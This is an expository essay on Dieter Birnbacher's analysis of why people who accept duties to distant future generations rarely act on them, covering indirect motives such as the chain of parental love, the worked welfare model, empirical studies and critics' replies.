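# Dieter Birnbacher on what motivates people to care for the distant future

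## Why do people who accept duties to the distant future so rarely act on them?

Dieter Birnbacher is a German moral philosopher and emeritus professor at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. His research centres on medical ethics, anthropology and Schopenhauer's thought, according to a biographical note by the BBVA Foundation. He has also written for decades on future ethics, which concerns what present people owe to future people. His main book on the subject, *Verantwortung für zukünftige Generationen* ("Responsibility for Future Generations"), came out in 1988.

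Birnbacher calls the difficulty of getting people to act on a moral rule they already accept the motivation problem. The philosopher Norman Care had introduced it to environmental ethicists in a 1982 paper. Birnbacher gave his own diagnosis and remedy in *What motivates us to care for the (distant) future?* (2006), a paper for a seminar in Paris. It became a chapter of the same title in *Intergenerational Justice* (2009), an Oxford volume edited by Axel Gosseries and Lukas Meyer. Birnbacher returned to the problem in a Warsaw lecture in October 2009 and in the closing chapter of *Klimaethik* (2022; first edition 2016), an introduction to climate ethics. Like the Paris paper, that chapter covers first the distance between words and deeds, then indirect motives, and then institutions that bind people to their principles.

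Birnbacher uses "the distant future" to mean the time of generations that people now alive will never meet. He leaves aside animals, as well as the generations that overlap with ours, for whom he thinks the problem is less acute.

### What the duty requires

The duty is equally strong however far in the future people live. Poisoning a well that people will drink from in 2300 is as wrong as poisoning one that people will drink from tomorrow, provided the harm is as great and as likely. Birnbacher credits this point to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick and finds much the same view in Kant.

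In the Warsaw lecture, *Responsibility for Future Generations*, Birnbacher (2009) disagrees with the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare about what is wrong with favouring the present. Hare held that it breaks the rule of universalisability, which requires like judgments of like cases. Birnbacher answers that everyone can follow the rule "Do more for your children than for your grandchildren", so it passes Hare's test. He argues that the preference for the present violates impartiality instead, because it depends on judging from one particular position in time. In *The Ethics of Long Term Environmental Responsibility*, Birnbacher (2011) calls this preference "generational nepotism".

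Philosophers of opposed schools can accept duties to the distant future. Communitarians, who confine duties to the members of a group, usually count the group's unborn members among them. Anyone who already holds that one should harm nobody can easily extend that principle to people not yet born. Birnbacher therefore regards accepting these duties as easier than acting on them.

Some critics object that ethics should supply norms that real people can follow, not ideal norms for fictitious ones. Birnbacher partly accepts this. He told his Warsaw audience that people do not automatically have a duty to bring about the ideal outcome. A strict utilitarian calculation might oblige a poor generation to save heavily for richer successors. He would cap such demands at a reasonable level, and he would not ask today's poorest countries to save for the future at all. His reasons for these concessions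 are pragmatic and depend on how far people are likely to comply with a norm. *Klimaethik* similarly presents an ideal climate ethics as a "guiding utopia" and covers non-ideal climate ethics in a separate chapter. On Birnbacher's view, a flood in 2300 matters just as much even if human weakness reduces what morality requires of a person.

### From accepting a rule to acting on it

Birnbacher distinguishes four steps in going from judging a rule right to doing what it says: acceptance, adoption, application and action. A commuter who drives to work and flies south every summer accepts the rule against harming later generations when she judges it right. She adopts it when she makes it one of the principles she lives by and part of how she sees herself. She applies it when she notices that it bears on her car and her flights. This takes some effort, because the rule concerns consequences and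 she has to know something about emissions. She acts on it when she changes how she travels, which in her case means keeping to a plan for years.

The commuter can fail at any of these steps, and she is more likely than it seems to fail at applying the principle to her own situation. A motorist who carelessly kills a pedestrian knows whom he has killed. The operator of a coal-fired power station adds to the heatwaves in which people die, but nobody can match one plant to one death because the causation, as Birnbacher puts it in *Klimaethik*, is too "diluted". The commuter also has a motive for not looking closely. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people adjust their beliefs to ease a conflict with their conduct, and Birnbacher infers from it that a strong wish to break a rule also makes people less able to see where the rule applies. An observer will then find it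 hard to tell whether her will was weak, she failed to recognise the situation, or she never held the principle as firmly as she said.

Whether acceptance and adoption are separate steps depends on an older dispute about moral motivation. Internalists, Bernard Williams among them, hold that anyone who has a moral reason to do something is to some degree motivated to do it, though perhaps not enough to go through with it. Externalists such as H. A. Prichard hold that a person can see the reason without feeling moved by it, so some further psychological mechanism has to connect the two. For an externalist, the commuter could sincerely agree with the rule and feel no motivation to follow it. Hare took the opposite extreme, holding that someone who breaks a rule year after year has not accepted it, whatever she says. If he is right, the motivation problem becomes one of distinguishing really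 accepting a rule from merely professing it.

Birnbacher accepts a weak form of internalism. He thinks that a person who accepts a moral principle believes it and also has some motive to act on it. But comfort, habit and expense nearly always work against that motive and can outweigh it, so a commuter who feels a real pull not to drive may still drive to work. There is therefore still a gap between accepting a principle and acting on it, as externalists say, and people need additional motives to close it.

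*Motivation of a Moral Subject*, a paper on Birnbacher's environmental ethics, reaches the same weak internalism but puts more emphasis on feeling. It argues that emotions also affect the cognitive side of people's attitude to nature, so without them a norm might never arise. If so, a lack of feeling for future people makes people less likely to accept duties to them, as well as less likely to act on those duties. Acceptance is then less secure than Birnbacher suggests when he treats the step from present to future people as a short one.

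### Duty, sympathy and reward

Birnbacher sorts motives into three kinds. Moral motives, such as conscience or a sense of duty, lead a person to do the right thing because it is right. Quasi-moral motives are altruistic feelings such as love, compassion and solidarity, which often lead to the same conduct but don't depend on a moral system. Non-moral motives are any others that happen to lead to the right act, such as the desire for recognition, self-respect or a place in the community.

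Any of these motives can be direct or indirect. Someone with a direct motive acts for the good of future people themselves, while someone with an indirect motive acts for a nearer goal and benefits future people as a side effect, as when the commuter gives up her car because the exhaust aggravates her daughter's asthma. Birnbacher is pessimistic only about direct motives.

Duty alone is occasionally enough. Kazi Huda, in *The Motivation Problem, Future Generations, and the Idea of "Leaving the Earth No Worse"* (2019), retells a story from the Volga famine of 1921, in which starving villagers would not touch the seed grain in a neighbouring field. "We do not steal from the future," they said. Huda considers such cases too rare to build on, and this one is ambiguous because seed grain also provides next year's harvest. Birnbacher thinks moral motives usually need support from quasi-moral and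 non-moral ones. Someone tempted to cheat a neighbour, for example, is held back by affection, shame and concern for her reputation as well as by conscience.

Affection needs a particular person as its object, and we cannot identify particular people in the distant future. They are, in Birnbacher's words, "objects of thought and calculation". He draws on Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt's *Tragic Choices* (1978), which describes how a society will spend heavily to rescue trapped miners when the same money would save more lives in prevention. Identified victims arouse emotion that statistical victims do not, and all victims in the distant future are statistical. Television strengthens the contrast because it can show an earthquake but not the desert of the next century. The argument goes back to David Hume, who denied that people feel any "love of mankind, merely as such". He allowed that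 any creature's misery affects us if somebody brings it near and depicts it vividly, and later experiments support this qualification.

Non-moral motives fail for a simpler reason. Distant generations cannot reward or punish people living now. Posterity may put up monuments, reprint books and name streets, but the benefactor will not live to see it. Horace boasted that he had made a monument more lasting than bronze, but Birnbacher thinks the hope of such lasting fame motivates only a small elite. He doubts that the thought of being remembered by their descendants does much to motivate everyone else. Children and grandchildren can complain about the debts they inherit, but great-great-grandchildren have no voice unless someone living speaks for them.

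In his 2011 essay, Birnbacher nevertheless argued that duties to distant people have sanctions. He said that schools had made the young care about the environment, that social pressure had built up against dumping waste and driving dirty cars, and that migration from the South would make Europeans feel the results of their own pollution. The two positions are compatible because all these sanctions come from people alive at the time. A commuter's fear of her colleagues' disapproval serves the future, but her concern is with her colleagues rather than future people.

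### Doubts about whether it will help

Even someone who cared intensely about the year 2300 would have to ask whether her actions would make any difference by then. Birnbacher distinguishes three uncertainties. First, the theories and scenarios behind a forecast may be wrong. Second, somebody may find another way to remove the hazard, at a date nobody can predict. If fusion power arrives in time, for example, some of today's sacrifices will have been unnecessary. Third, the result depends on other people. One household's energy saving is negligible unless others join in, and even if a whole generation saves energy, the next generation can squander it.

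Motivation tends to be unstable without what psychologists call a "control belief", a person's belief that suitable action will achieve its goal. Someone can inspect the results of aid to a distant country, but nobody who acts for the distant future will ever learn how it turned out. They risk what Birnbacher describes as squandering moral resources on projects that fail for reasons beyond their control.

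Birnbacher argues in his 2011 essay that uncertainty about a harm excuses inaction only if people can easily prevent the harm once better estimates arrive and can live tolerably with the threat in the meantime. He doubts that climate change meets either condition, since the damage may be irreversible before it is proven. Uncertainty therefore weakens people's motive to act more than their duty to act, and they may well mistake the weaker motive for a weaker duty.

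### What surveys and experiments add

Birnbacher cites opinion research as evidence that people accept the duty. When Ben Minteer and Robert Manning asked a representative sample of Vermont residents why nature mattered, "future generations" was among the three values that respondents named most often and ranked highest. His main evidence that people fail to act on the duty is a 2001 study of a representative sample in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Half of those interviewed said climate change had a "high" or "very high" potential for catastrophe, and 54 per cent saw great or very great dangers to society in it, but only 11 per cent connected responsibility for it with their own behaviour.

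The 11 per cent figure is weaker evidence that people fail to act on their resolutions than it seems, because it measures where they place responsibility, not what they did. A respondent who drove little, or who thought one driver's emissions too small to matter, could have denied responsibility with a clear conscience. The result fits better with people failing to apply a duty to their own case than with people failing to act on it.

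Birnbacher takes the "low cost hypothesis" from the environmental ethicist Christoph Baumgartner. It holds that the less people have to give up to follow a moral principle about conservation, the more readily they follow it. On that basis he doubted in 2006 that any government could impose a fuel tax high enough to stop the growth of road traffic, except in an acute crisis. In an interview with Hanna Schudy (2012), he remarked that people want both an intact natural world for later generations and the freedom to drive, and that politicians are wary of telling them they can't have both. In the 2011 essay, however, he complained that politicians underrate the public's readiness to support supposedly unpopular environmental policies.

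More direct evidence on feeling comes from four experiments with 4,698 participants. Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, tested whether people care less about future suffering and, if so, whether they imagine it will hurt less. In the first experiment, 399 people read about Mary, who trips while jogging and breaks her ankle. Half read a version set in 2022 and half a version set in 2047. Readers of the 2047 version felt slightly less distress (0.23 of a standard deviation), but their estimates of Mary's pain did not differ significantly. A second experiment with 672 people, in which Mary struggles for breath, gave the same pattern. In both experiments, the pain estimates were slightly lower for the future version, so a small bias remains possible, although a further replication with only the pain question again found no difference.

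In the third experiment, Coleman and DeSteno offered 2,448 participants the chance to give up to $20 to a real charity that fights air pollution, and described its beneficiaries as living either now or 200 years from now. The decisions of five participants, drawn at random, would be carried out. Participants gave $10.50 on average when the beneficiaries were living now and $9.89 when they were living in the future. Lower empathy statistically accounted for the difference. The gap is real, but its small size may be more striking to a reader of Birnbacher, since people gave almost half of the $20 to help strangers two centuries away. They were giving away a windfall that most of them would never receive, so their generosity cost them very little, and the low cost hypothesis would predict generosity under those conditions.

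In the last experiment, some participants spent thirty seconds picturing a sufferer 200 years ahead, including her expression and the sounds she made. Their empathy rose to the level that others reported for a sufferer today. Imagining future suffering in Hume's "lively colours" evidently increases empathy, at least briefly, but Coleman and DeSteno did not test whether the feeling lasted or would have led anyone in that experiment to give money.

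One result from the second experiment is a problem for Birnbacher's starting point. Participants rated their agreement with the statement that we should care about people born 25, 50 or 100 years from now, even to the point of valuing their lives equally with lives today. On a scale from 1 to 7, with a midpoint of 4, the average was 3.81 among those who had read about a present sufferer and 4.33 among those who had read about a future one. When asked to choose between treating three patients now and 300 patients in fifty years, they leaned towards the three. Almost everybody may agree that we have some responsibility to later generations, but the principle that lives count equally no matter when people live is much stronger, and these American participants were lukewarm about it. Part of the apparent failure to act on this principle may be that people don't hold it.

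### Discounting as weak motivation

Economists commonly discount future benefits and harms, shrinking them by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. At a rate *r*, a harm of size *H* in *t* years counts today as *H*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. At 3 per cent, a harm 200 years away counts about 1/370 as much as the same harm today.

Birnbacher accepts discounting for money wherever one can expect a positive real rate of interest, because a sum saved today will then buy more later. He also accepts that growing uncertainty can justify discounting. He objects to pure time preference, the preference for a benefit merely because it comes sooner. Birnbacher thinks a person with this preference knows how large a future loss will be but is less moved by it. He therefore rejects the economists' description of it as short-sightedness, including A. C. Pigou's phrase a defective "telescopic faculty", which suggests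 that people see distant goods as smaller than they are. That would be an error about size, like that of a mountaineer who underrates the height he still has to climb. On Birnbacher's view, the discount rate describes how people are disposed to act and does not measure what the future is worth.

The experiments support half of this. Coleman and DeSteno's participants expected Mary to suffer about as much in 2047 as in 2022 but minded less, as one would predict if distance in time affects motivation but not estimates of how much she will suffer. But someone could agree that her ankle will hurt just as much and still believe, on reflection, that the pain matters less, and the lukewarm answers on equal worth suggest that some people do. Birnbacher has shown that people who discount the future need not be misjudging the facts, but the evidence is mixed for the further claim that they share his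 valuation and merely fail to act on it.

### Distant contemporaries

Huda accepts most of this diagnosis but doubts that it applies only to the future. He thinks we don't regularly act from a sense of duty towards living people on the other side of the globe, whom we have no chance of meeting. We don't reliably act from altruism towards them either, though he thinks we should, since true altruism doesn't depend on distance in space, time or society. If direct motives are unreliable even towards living people, their weakness is a general feature of moral life.

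Birnbacher already concedes much of this. He says that love of humanity and international solidarity are weaker motives than egoism, family ties and patriotism, and that universalist moralities have always required more of people than their sympathy moves them to do. Huda's remark about true altruism does not count against him either, because it is about what altruism ought to be, while the motivation problem is about what moves people.

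The dispute is thus about whether distance in time adds anything to other kinds of distance. It reduces empathy a little. Mary was always an invented stranger in the experiments, and changing only the date lowered empathy for her by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. Huda is therefore largely right, as far as sympathy goes, that future people are an extreme case of a familiar neglect. Time matters more for the other two obstacles. A farmer in Bangladesh whose fields flood can protest, migrate or appear on the evening news, and a donor can find out whether the sea wall held. The farmer's descendants in 2300 can do nothing to us or for us, and no one alive today will learn whether we helped them.

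## Can love for children and grandchildren protect people born centuries later?

In a passage that Huda quotes, the Australian philosopher John Passmore wrote, "Men do not love their grand-children's grand-children." He reasoned that people cannot love what they do not know. But someone who loves her grandchildren hopes that they too will have grandchildren to love, and to that extent she also cares about those later children. This is Passmore's chain of love. If each generation looks after its children and grandchildren, every later generation will have somebody to provide for it without anyone needing to feel anything for strangers in 2300.

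Birnbacher treats the chain of love between generations as the best-known indirect motive for serving the distant future. Parents can judge what will be good for their children better than what will be good for people three generations on, and they pursue it with more energy. On this model, a series of short-range responsibilities can benefit the whole line of generations as much as a more far-sighted ethic, or more.

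Birnbacher distinguishes two versions, which explain parental care differently. In the first, parents have an inborn tendency to make sacrifices for their children, whatever their own parents did for them. In the second, people learn to provide for their children by copying how their parents provided for them, so only the first generation needs a motive from outside the chain. If care is inborn, the children of a selfish generation will still care for their own children, despite the damage that generation does. If it is learned, they have no good example to copy, and the chain may end with them.

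### The worked example

Birnbacher uses a small model to show how the chain could reach beyond the people anyone loves. Each generation's total welfare *T* consists of its own welfare *W*, half the total welfare of its children's generation and a quarter of the total welfare of its grandchildren's generation:

*T*ₙ = *W*ₙ + 0.5 *T*ₙ₊₁ + 0.25 *T*ₙ₊₂

The numbers 0.5 and 0.25 are sympathy factors, the shares of a later generation's welfare that count as part of an earlier generation's own. The first three of the six generations do well, but everyone can foresee a shortage that will begin in the adult years of generation 4 and last through generation 6. Generation 1 could prevent it by giving up one unit of its own welfare, for instance by investing heavily in fusion power to replace fossil fuels from generation 4 onwards.

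| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own welfare without the investment | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total welfare without the investment | 5.94 | 5.69 | 4.38 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Own welfare with the investment | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total welfare with the investment | 7.75 | 9.25 | 8.5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The totals have to be calculated backwards from the last generation. Without the investment, generation 6 has no successors, so its total is 1. Generation 5 has 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, generation 4 has 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 2, and so on back to generation 1, which has 5.94. With the investment, generation 1 has 7.75, so its sacrifice is worthwhile by its own standards, although the shortage begins with its great-grandchildren, for whom it has no direct sympathy.

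Birnbacher finds the model attractive because it requires no heroism or dramatic sacrifice. People need only some foresight and the will to make long-term plans out of affection for their children and grandchildren.

### How far the concern reaches

The following calculations are not Birnbacher's, but they follow from his formula. Substituting the formula into itself gives the weights that generation 1 in effect places on the own welfare of each generation from 1 to 6: 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.25. Grandchildren count as much as children because they are counted twice, once directly (0.25) and once through their parents (0.5 × 0.5). The investment takes one unit from generation 1 and gives three units each to generations 4, 5 and 6. Generation 1 values those gains at 3 × (0.375 + 0.3125 + 0.25) = 2.81.

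All of that benefit depends on the assumption that parents care about their children's total welfare, including what the children will feel about their own children. If generation 1 cared only about how well its children and grandchildren themselves lived, it would give generations 4 to 6 no weight, and the investment would be a pure loss.

The result also depends on the size of the sympathy factors, which Birnbacher chose for illustration and did not derive from data. With factors of 0.3 and 0.1, the weights of generations 4, 5 and 6 fall to 0.087, 0.045 and 0.022. Generation 1 then values the benefit at 0.46 units, less than the one unit it has to give up. Investing would lower its total from 3.62 to 3.09, so these parents let the shortage happen even though they still love their children and grandchildren.

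Even with Birnbacher's own factors, concern fades with distance. After the first few generations, the weight falls by about 19 per cent at each step. At 25 years to a generation, people living in 2300 would count for about 7 per cent as much as people today, and the twentieth generation would count for about 1.3 per cent. Suppose that giving up one unit now would prevent a loss of three units in every generation from some date onwards. Generation 1 gains by giving up the unit if the losses begin in generation 12, but not if they begin in generation 13, some 300 years away. An impartial observer would give it up in both cases. The chain can therefore motivate people to prevent a shortage that begins with their great-grandchildren, but it gives them little reason to prevent a slow leak from a waste store or a rise in sea level that becomes serious only after many generations.

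The weights would not fade if the two sympathy factors added up to 1. But then each generation would have to value the welfare of its children and grandchildren, taken together, as highly as its own.

If generation 2 or 3 could make the same investment just as effectively, generation 1 would also do better to leave it to them, because generation 1 gives their sacrifice only half the weight of its own. Its total would then be 8.25 instead of 7.75. Waiting does no harm if the remedy works quickly. But if the remedy takes several generations to work, or the damage is irreversible, generations that love their descendants can keep leaving the job to them until it is too late.

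### Parents and generations

Birnbacher himself calls the model "hopelessly unrealistic" in treating a generation as a single agent. Politicians, economic planners and heads of families make the decisions, and their power to affect later welfare varies enormously. Wealthy parents usually leave their money to children who would be well off without it, while older people of modest means have little to spare. Similarly, the regions where future shortages will probably hurt most are also the least able to pay for preventing them.

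His objection is about more than unequal wealth. A whole generation that invests in clean energy improves its children's prospects, but one parent who does so hardly affects their own child's, because nearly all the benefit goes to other people's descendants. A mother who wants to help her daughter will do better to pay for a good school or a house on higher ground, and she may add to emissions by driving her daughter to that school. Even a great-great-grandchild will have fifteen other great-great-grandparents, so a family cannot do much for its remote descendants without doing it for everybody's.

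One reply is that parents can have reasons together that none of them has alone. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, imagines three people drowning: Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger to both families. Hiroko and Nadezhda can save exactly two of them, and only by working together. Neither has a special reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save both their children. Mogensen suggests that when people now alive decide together about something like climate change, they may likewise have a joint reason to favour the next generation as a whole, because its members are their children.

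The example works because neither woman can save her own child without the other. But a driver can help her daughter without joining any climate agreement, and she can benefit from an agreement even if she ignores it. Mogensen's argument gives parents a good reason to support common policies, but little motive to act before other parents do.

### The childless, and love that fades

The American philosopher Ernest Partridge (2001), in *Future Generations*, raises two objections to a closely related idea in John Rawls's theory of justice. In that theory, people choose fair principles without knowing which generation they belong to. To make sure they save for later generations, Rawls supposes that they are "heads of families" who care about the next generation or two. Partridge objects that this implies childless people cannot care about the future and so have no duty to provide for it. He also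 objects that parents love a child more than a grandchild, and each later generation less still, until the love is negligible within very few generations. He considers this a worse form of discounting the future than the economists'.

The first objection is decisive against anyone who derives the duty from parenthood. It is weaker against Birnbacher, who thinks that everyone has the duty and treats parental love only as a motive for fulfilling it. Childless people may also be attached to nephews, nieces and younger friends, and Partridge himself thinks that people can care about the remote future out of a wish for self-transcendence, meaning a wish to contribute to something beyond their own lives. Still, a policy that relied on parental love alone would fail to motivate many voters.

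Partridge's second objection is right that concern declines over the generations, but on Birnbacher's figures it declines more slowly than Partridge suggests. If love halved at each step, the sixth generation would count for about 3 per cent. In the chain it counts for 25 per cent, because each generation cares about what the next one cares about. A decline of 19 per cent per generation corresponds to a discount rate of a little under 0.9 per cent a year, well below the 3 per cent that many economists use. With the lower factors of 0.3 and 0.1, however, the weight eventually halves with each generation, or falls by 2.8 per cent a year. Whether the chain's discount rate is well below the economists' rate therefore depends on how much parents' welfare rises and falls with their children's, and nobody can settle that by reflecting on the model.

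A chain of duties would avoid both objections. According to *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation* (1992), people today owe it to the children now alive to provide for them, and those children will owe the same to theirs. Anyone who ruins conditions for later generations wrongs children alive today, because those children will be unable to meet their own obligations and still live well. The duty is owed to all of today's children, so it binds childless people too, and it need not weaken from one generation to the next. But people would have to act on it from a sense of duty, which Birnbacher thinks is usually too weak by itself, so the chain is better as a justification than as a motive.

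### "Leaving the earth no worse"

Huda tries to repair the chain by asking people to think only about the next generation. He proposes that they should not unnecessarily make the earth worse than it was when they received it from their parents. If each generation passes on the earth in the condition it received it, that condition never declines.

Huda believes that this answers both of Partridge's objections. A person without children can understand the rule, just as she can see that she shouldn't throw a banana peel on her neighbour's path, where the neighbour or the postman may slip on it. He also argues that the concern does not fade, because the rule does not require anyone to care about remote descendants. He adds that the rule demands no unrealistic sacrifices and appeals to affection for people one can meet.

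The idea is less new than Huda suggests. According to Partridge, the international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss proposed in 1989 that each generation should leave the planet in at least as good a condition as it received it. Weiss offered this as a principle of justice, while Huda offers it as a solution to the motivation problem.

The rule is easy to grasp and does not require anyone to estimate the welfare of people centuries away. But the word "unnecessarily" leaves a large gap, since most people who drive to work, for example, think they need to. Small losses also add up. If each generation let things slip by 2 per cent, which it might not even notice, a third would be gone after twenty generations. And no generation can hand on the oil it has burned. Partridge sensibly answers that we owe our successors the opportunity to obtain what the resource provided, such as energy, and not the resource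 itself.

Harms that appear late are a more serious problem for Huda. Suppose that a company buries waste in containers that will hold for 150 years. If "worse" means worse for the next generation to live in, the company has kept the rule, and people born later will bear the harm. If "worse" also covers hidden dangers, the company has broken the rule. But then the rule protects people other than our children and neighbours, and affection for those nearby no longer motivates us to follow it. The banana peel example avoids this problem because someone will slip on the peel tomorrow. The demands of Huda's rule don't weaken over time, but people's motive for following it still does.

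### Do living children already represent the future?

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn (2008), in *Public Policies Against Global Warming*, draws a very different conclusion from parental love. He was arguing against economists such as Nicholas Stern, who led a well-known British review of climate change and, like Birnbacher, rejects pure time preference. Sinn sees no sign that parents care too little about their offspring. Future people will not arrive "from Mars", he writes, but already have people among the living to represent them. In his view, those who say that people discount too heavily suppose that philosophers know better than parents how much weight children should have, which he calls "Nirvana ethics". He also thinks this position is politically futile, since voters who discount the future in their private decisions will elect politicians who do the same.

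In *Klimaethik*, Birnbacher replies that Sinn's claim resembles the nineteenth-century argument that women needed no vote because their fathers and husbands already represented them. He adds that the claim fits badly with the rest of Sinn's work, in which Sinn criticises the methods of German climate policy, such as the promotion of biofuels, but shares its concern for later generations. Sinn does show this concern in his 2008 paper, where he argues that damage from warming is a reason to extract fossil fuels more slowly than markets would.

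The comparison with women's suffrage is fair in that a husband's interests could conflict with his wife's, just as the interests of parents who enjoy cheap fuel conflict with those of people who will live with the consequences. It is less apt because women could speak for themselves as soon as the law allowed it, while people in 2300 will always need somebody living to speak for them. Sinn is right that the living must represent them, but he gives no reason to think that love for one's children makes anyone a good representative of people ten generations later. On Birnbacher's own figures, such a representative would give them less than a tenth of the weight she gives herself.

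Discounting also treats the living representatives unequally. According to *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, a 3 per cent rate of pure time preference with 25 years between generations counts the lifetime welfare of people over 50 twice as heavily as that of their children and four times as heavily as that of their grandchildren, many of whom are alive now. Sinn proposes parents' love as the standard, but probably few parents would endorse those proportions.

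Sinn and Birnbacher both think that policies need support from motives voters actually have, and both expect those motives to favour the near future. They disagree about what follows for ethics. Sinn uses people's existing concern for their offspring to measure how much the future should count. Birnbacher treats that concern as a useful motive and judges its results by his impartial standard. He can therefore reject the rule "Do more for your children than for your grandchildren" as a principle and still welcome the efforts of parents who live by it. In his view, people also have a duty to later generations whom this love doesn't reach.

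Even if we allow more room for family loyalty, the duty to later descendants need not shrink as love for them does. Derek Parfit argued that a person may care more about her children than about strangers, and less about each later generation of descendants, but should never give a descendant less weight than she owes any stranger. Mogensen, who defends some discounting on grounds of kinship, accepts this limit. He points out that discounting at 1.5 per cent a year for 500 years would be permissible only if one could value a benefit to one of us above the same benefit to each of 1,710 strangers alive today, which he considers "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". Kinship also gives a European no reason to favour Bangladeshis living now over Bangladeshis living later, since she is equally unrelated to both.

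### Learning generosity from the previous generation

The second version of the chain, in which people copy their parents, has some experimental support. In experiments published in 2002, Kimberly Wade-Benzoni asked participants to divide resources between themselves and later participants, who stood for later generations. Birnbacher reports that people's generosity towards their successors depended heavily on how generous the previous owner of the resources had been, or how generous they believed that owner had been. They seem to have treated the previous owner's conduct as a social norm and followed it. This agrees with Albert Bandura's theory that people learn moral conduct by imitating models.

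The finding is encouraging because a generous generation could set an example that outlasts it, and even a belief in past generosity may help. But stinginess can spread in the same way. People who think their parents' generation used up the oil and left them the debts can use that as an excuse to do the same. The successors in these experiments were also fellow participants, not anyone's children, so the results support imitation but provide little evidence about love.

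Birnbacher cites Luc Arrondel and André Masson, who found that the way parents provide for their children, whether through a bequest, financial help or education, is closely correlated with the way their own parents provided for them. Imitation may explain this, but so may inherited wealth, since families with property to leave often had it in the previous generation. Birnbacher also follows the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy in noting that many parents hope for help from their children in old age. This gives parents a reason to want their children to prosper, but little reason to protect the climate for people living in the twenty-third century.

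All this evidence concerns how people hand on money and other resources. It doesn't show whether having a child makes people more careful about the environment. Comparing parents with childless people wouldn't show this either, because the two groups may have differed before the parents had children. A better test would follow the same people from before their first child's birth until some years after it. It would record how much they drive, fly and heat their homes as well as how worried they say they are about the climate, because a new parent may well worry more and still buy a bigger car.

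## Can shared values, group loyalty and the search for meaning serve the distant future?

Besides parental love, Birnbacher describes three indirect motives that don't depend on having a family. People may want something they value to last, feel loyal to a group that will outlive them, or find meaning in work that earlier generations began and later ones will continue.

### Things people want to last

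Birnbacher finds the first motive outlined in Passmore and developed more fully in H. P. Visser 't Hooft, who wrote a book on justice to future generations. Somebody who loves Bach's music hopes that people will go on playing it after her death, so she has a reason to support whatever keeps it alive, such as choirs, music lessons and a public that takes it seriously. If enough people share her attachment and pass it on, they create a tradition that can preserve the music for centuries, even though each of them cares only about Bach. Birnbacher expects the same of people who love wild landscapes. He cites the psychologist Elisabeth Kals and her colleagues, who found that emotional affinity with nature was an important predictor of willingness to protect it.

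In a passage quoted in Partridge's *Why Care About the Future?* (1981), Passmore calls it self-contradictory to say that one loves a place or an institution but doesn't care what happens to it after one's death. Partridge adds a psychological "law of import transference", according to which people come to feel that what matters to them matters in itself. But he also sees that this feeling need not benefit anyone later. A miser values money for itself, and an art collector may lock paintings in a vault simply to possess them. Neither need care much what happens to the hoard afterwards. Attachment leads to concern for the future only in people who want the thing to flourish whoever owns it.

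Birnbacher reads the American conservationist Aldo Leopold as an early user of this strategy. Leopold thought that most people could not foresee the delayed effects of their treatment of the land, so appeals to future benefits would not guide them well enough. In his "land ethic" of 1949, he asks them to see themselves as part of nature instead of its conquerors, and to love, respect and admire it for its own sake. On Birnbacher's reading, the ultimate purpose is still human welfare, and love of the land leads people to protect it where foresight cannot. A farmer with this attitude will look after her soil without calculating who will eat from it in 2300. The strategy works best if she doesn't think of it as one, because if she valued a marsh only as a means to human welfare, she would drain it as soon as somebody persuaded her that a field would be better for later people.

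But people protect what they love, which may not be what later generations need most. Many people love whales and old forests, while few feel much for an aquifer or a stable concentration of carbon dioxide. Birnbacher doubts that later generations will suffer from never seeing live members of species that only our efforts now save from extinction. He also wonders how much use our libraries of classical literature will be to people whose interests may have changed radically. Meanwhile, we may be using up resources that will prove more vital to them than we can guess. He considers misdirected effort the most important limitation shared by all the indirect motives, including the chain of love, because people could have put that effort into the world's present problems.

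Someone who loves Bach would reject part of this. If the music is valuable in itself, her efforts are not wasted just because nobody in 2300 wants to listen to it. Birnbacher judges the motive by its benefit to people, and by that standard its worth depends on how well we guess what they will value or need.

### Loyalty to a group

Communitarian philosophers such as Avner de-Shalit, who wrote *Why Posterity Matters* (1995), link firm roots in a community to concern for its future. Birnbacher expects this concern to be more reliable than concern for abstractions such as humanity. A person who thinks of himself as a German, a Christian or a scientist can hardly be indifferent to what becomes of Germany, Christianity or science. He may belong to several such groups, and his concerns for their futures may conflict. Some groups, such as political movements, define themselves by a project that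 will take generations.

Birnbacher calls such collective aims a "mixed blessing". Imperialism, colonialism and the world revolution all had devoted followers who worked for a future they would not see, and he thinks these projects harmed the people who came later. A strong and lasting motive therefore does not guarantee a good result. Even a harmless group gives its members a reason to help its later members without giving them a reason to avoid harming outsiders.

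Birnbacher calls this motive community bonding, a term he takes from Norman Care, who used it to argue that people cannot feel such a bond with future generations.

### Care's argument

Care wanted to know what could motivate citizens of a free society to make serious sacrifices for later generations without being forced to by law. He considered three possible motives, which Huda sets out in *The Motivation Problem, Future Generations*.

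Like Birnbacher after him, Care ruled out love or concern for future people because they are faceless. He argued that their interests can't move us either, because we don't know what they will want, hope for or fear. If someone claimed to love future people, Care would conclude that something else, such as a drug, had caused the feeling.

Community bonding is "a sense of belonging to some joint enterprise with others". It includes solidarity, loyalty and trust, and a member who lets the others down may feel guilt or regret. Norman Care held that people can be partners in an enterprise only if they can exchange ideas about its purpose. We can't do this with people in 2300, so any guilt we feel towards them must be of another kind.

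The remaining candidate is an "extended or unbounded" sense of shared fate, the feeling that all human beings are in life together, wherever and whenever they live. It doesn't require people to know each other or exchange ideas, so it could include the distant future. Care found it intelligible but doubted that people have it to any reliable degree, given the institutions and moral beliefs of his society. Developing it might take "something close to an overhaul" of that society.

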